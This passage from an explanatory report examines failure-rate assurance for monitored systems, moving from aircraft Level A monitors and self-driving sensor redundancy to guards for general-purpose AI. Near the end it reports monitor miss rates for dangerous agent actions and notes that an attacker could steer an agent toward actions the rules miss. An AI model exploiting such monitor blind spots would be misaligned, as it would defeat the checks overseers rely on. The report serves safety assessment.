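### Aircraft and the Level A monitor

Civil aviation also uses a target of 10⁻⁹, but per hour of flight. Littlewood and Rushby explain where it comes from. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. If no catastrophe is to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each condition must occur less than about once in 10⁹ hours.

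The aircraft guidelines that let a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor count as Level A mostly specify what developers must do, and they do not measure the pair's failure rate. Rushby roughly matches Level C to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and Level A to 10⁻⁹. An assessor can use these rates in the bound for a monitored architecture, M + FA × PB, to see how good the monitor must be. Here M is the failure rate due to shared machinery, FA is the main channel's failure rate, and PB is the monitor's probability of imperfection. With FA at 10⁻⁵, PB must be no higher than 10⁻⁴ for the bound to reach 10⁻⁹, even if M is zero. The value of 10⁻³ that Littlewood and Rushby call modest would give 10⁻⁸, ten times too high.

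The rule therefore fits the theory if Level A work on a simple monitor makes imperfection very unlikely and the shared machinery almost never fails. Both are possible, but following the guidelines does not by itself prove either.

Aircraft accidents suggest that such a claim is weakest at the step where engineers decide whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute accidents to modern aircraft to this step, and report that none resulted from a later failure to verify that the system met its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not adequately address the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow. A Level A monitor with the same gap in its requirements could pass every check and still miss the hazard.

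Even when the monitor catches a failure, the aircraft loses a function, in this example once in 100,000 hours. If losing that function would be catastrophic, the system and its monitor together miss the target by a factor of 10,000 unless something else takes over.

Regulators' experts have had doubts about relying on one complex channel. Littlewood and Rushby cite a position paper in which specialists from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe recommended fault tolerance through diverse and redundant implementations or simple design. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this as a kind of claim limit, though it calls for a different design instead of setting a minimum failure probability.

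If the main channel is a neural network, a Level C rating can't supply its failure rate. The rating is evidence about conventional software development, and no equivalent record links the development of learned systems to a failure rate. If testing supports only 10⁻³ per hour for the network, PB would have to be 10⁻⁶ to reach the same target, a hundred times smaller than the lowest value Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. Run-time assurance, the aviation term for guarding a complex function with a simpler one and the subject of the industry standard ASTM F3269, can still make such an aircraft much safer, but the Level C rule does not automatically apply to it.

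### Separate sensors in self-driving cars

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has argued for multiplying the failure rates of two separate sensing subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. If their failures are close to independent, the company can test each subsystem separately and needs far less driving to validate the combination.

Independence between subsystems could greatly reduce the testing needed. If two subsystems each miss one hazard in 10,000 and their misses are independent, their joint miss rate is 10⁻⁸. Showing that directly, with 99% confidence, would take about 460 million hazards without a joint miss, compared with about 46,000 hazards without a miss to support 10⁻⁴ for each subsystem.

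But testing each subsystem on its own doesn't show how often they miss together. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses would raise the joint miss rate to about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the product of their individual miss rates, without changing the separate test results.

Subsystems that use different types of sensors should share fewer failures than two camera systems because, for example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. But a child hidden behind a parked van is hard for every sensor on the car to detect, and heavy spray can affect both cameras and lidar. Eckhardt and Lee's model applies whenever some situations are harder than others for both subsystems, however different their technology.

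The theory of possibly perfect checkers does not help here either. Both subsystems have to interpret a complicated scene, so neither can plausibly be called perfect. Even if one were perfect, both could still depend on the same planner, map or brakes.

A more defensible approach would record both subsystems on the same drives and examine what one did whenever the other failed. With a camera miss rate of 10⁻⁴, about 300 camera failures, all caught by the radar and lidar, would support a joint miss rate of at most 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. Observing that many failures would take about three million hazards, and the resulting bound would still be 100 times higher than the product of the two subsystems' miss rates.

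### Numbers for general-purpose AI

A failure-rate claim is hard even to state precisely for a general-purpose model and its monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as a justified claim that certain harmful behaviour will not occur, or will occur very rarely, such as no more than once in a million demands. By that definition, making a model more reliable provides assurance only if someone can also justify a limit on how often it fails.

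Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national AI safety frameworks in 2024 and found none that mentioned compensating for a weakly assured model with a separate, strongly assured guard. A framework that does not treat the guard as a separate part of the system has no obvious place for a failure rate covering the model and guard together.

Bloomfield and Rushby note one exception, a proposal called "guaranteed safe AI" and a related British government research programme. Its supporters want quantitative guarantees based on a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Bloomfield and Rushby think this approach covers only three of the eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems. It does not explicitly address hazard analysis, validation of the safety requirements or the overall safety case, which they consider the most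 important and failure-prone steps. In their 2025 report, they call such proposals speculative.

The developer of a general model faces a more basic problem, because hazards depend on where people use it. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately from the aircraft it runs in. The same reasoning applies to a language model. In the infusion example, a failure means exceeding a maximum dose, and the hospital's patients determine the operational profile. If a bank uses the same model to approve payments, both the definition of failure and the operational profile change. A single pfd for the model and its monitors across all uses would have no clear meaning.

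Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave much of the work to whoever builds the application. It is hard to specify how any AI system works and to verify that it meets its safety requirements. A general-purpose model adds difficulties at the earlier steps, since its developer cannot fully describe the environment, requirements or hazards of applications that do not yet exist.

A failure-rate claim also depends on what counts as part of the system. An AI service has to distribute updates, for example, and Bloomfield and Rushby point to the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted computers around the world in 2024. Failures like this count toward the system's total allowed risk. If a hospital accepts a total failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per infusion and updates account for half of it, the AI and checker together can account for only the other half.

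Published tests of monitors provide some of the evidence needed for a numerical failure-rate claim. In Yang's experiment, a set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of one collection of dangerous agent actions and 53% of another. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in one task out of 10,000 and these rules are its only check. It would cause harm in about 13 tasks per million if those actions resembled the first collection, and in about 53 if they resembled the second. A developer must know which dangerous actions the agent attempts in real use to choose between these figures. An attacker can raise the rate of harm by steering the agent towards actions the rules miss.

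Bloomfield and Rushby place safety cases on a spectrum by how much credit they give the AI itself. At one end, the safety case assumes nothing about the AI's reliability, which means setting pA to 1 in the product bound. The pair's pfd is then at most pB plus the allowance for shared causes. In the infusion example, the claim would weaken from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻², a factor of 500. An extremely well-assured checker could support a claim of 10⁻⁴, but a much lower claim would need some credit for the AI.

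For systems whose failures people can tolerate, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup without knowing how often its agent deletes files by mistake. They warn that this approach does not work directly where harm would be irreversible or too large for society to accept. A justified failure rate would be most valuable in those cases, where learning it from experience would also be most dangerous.
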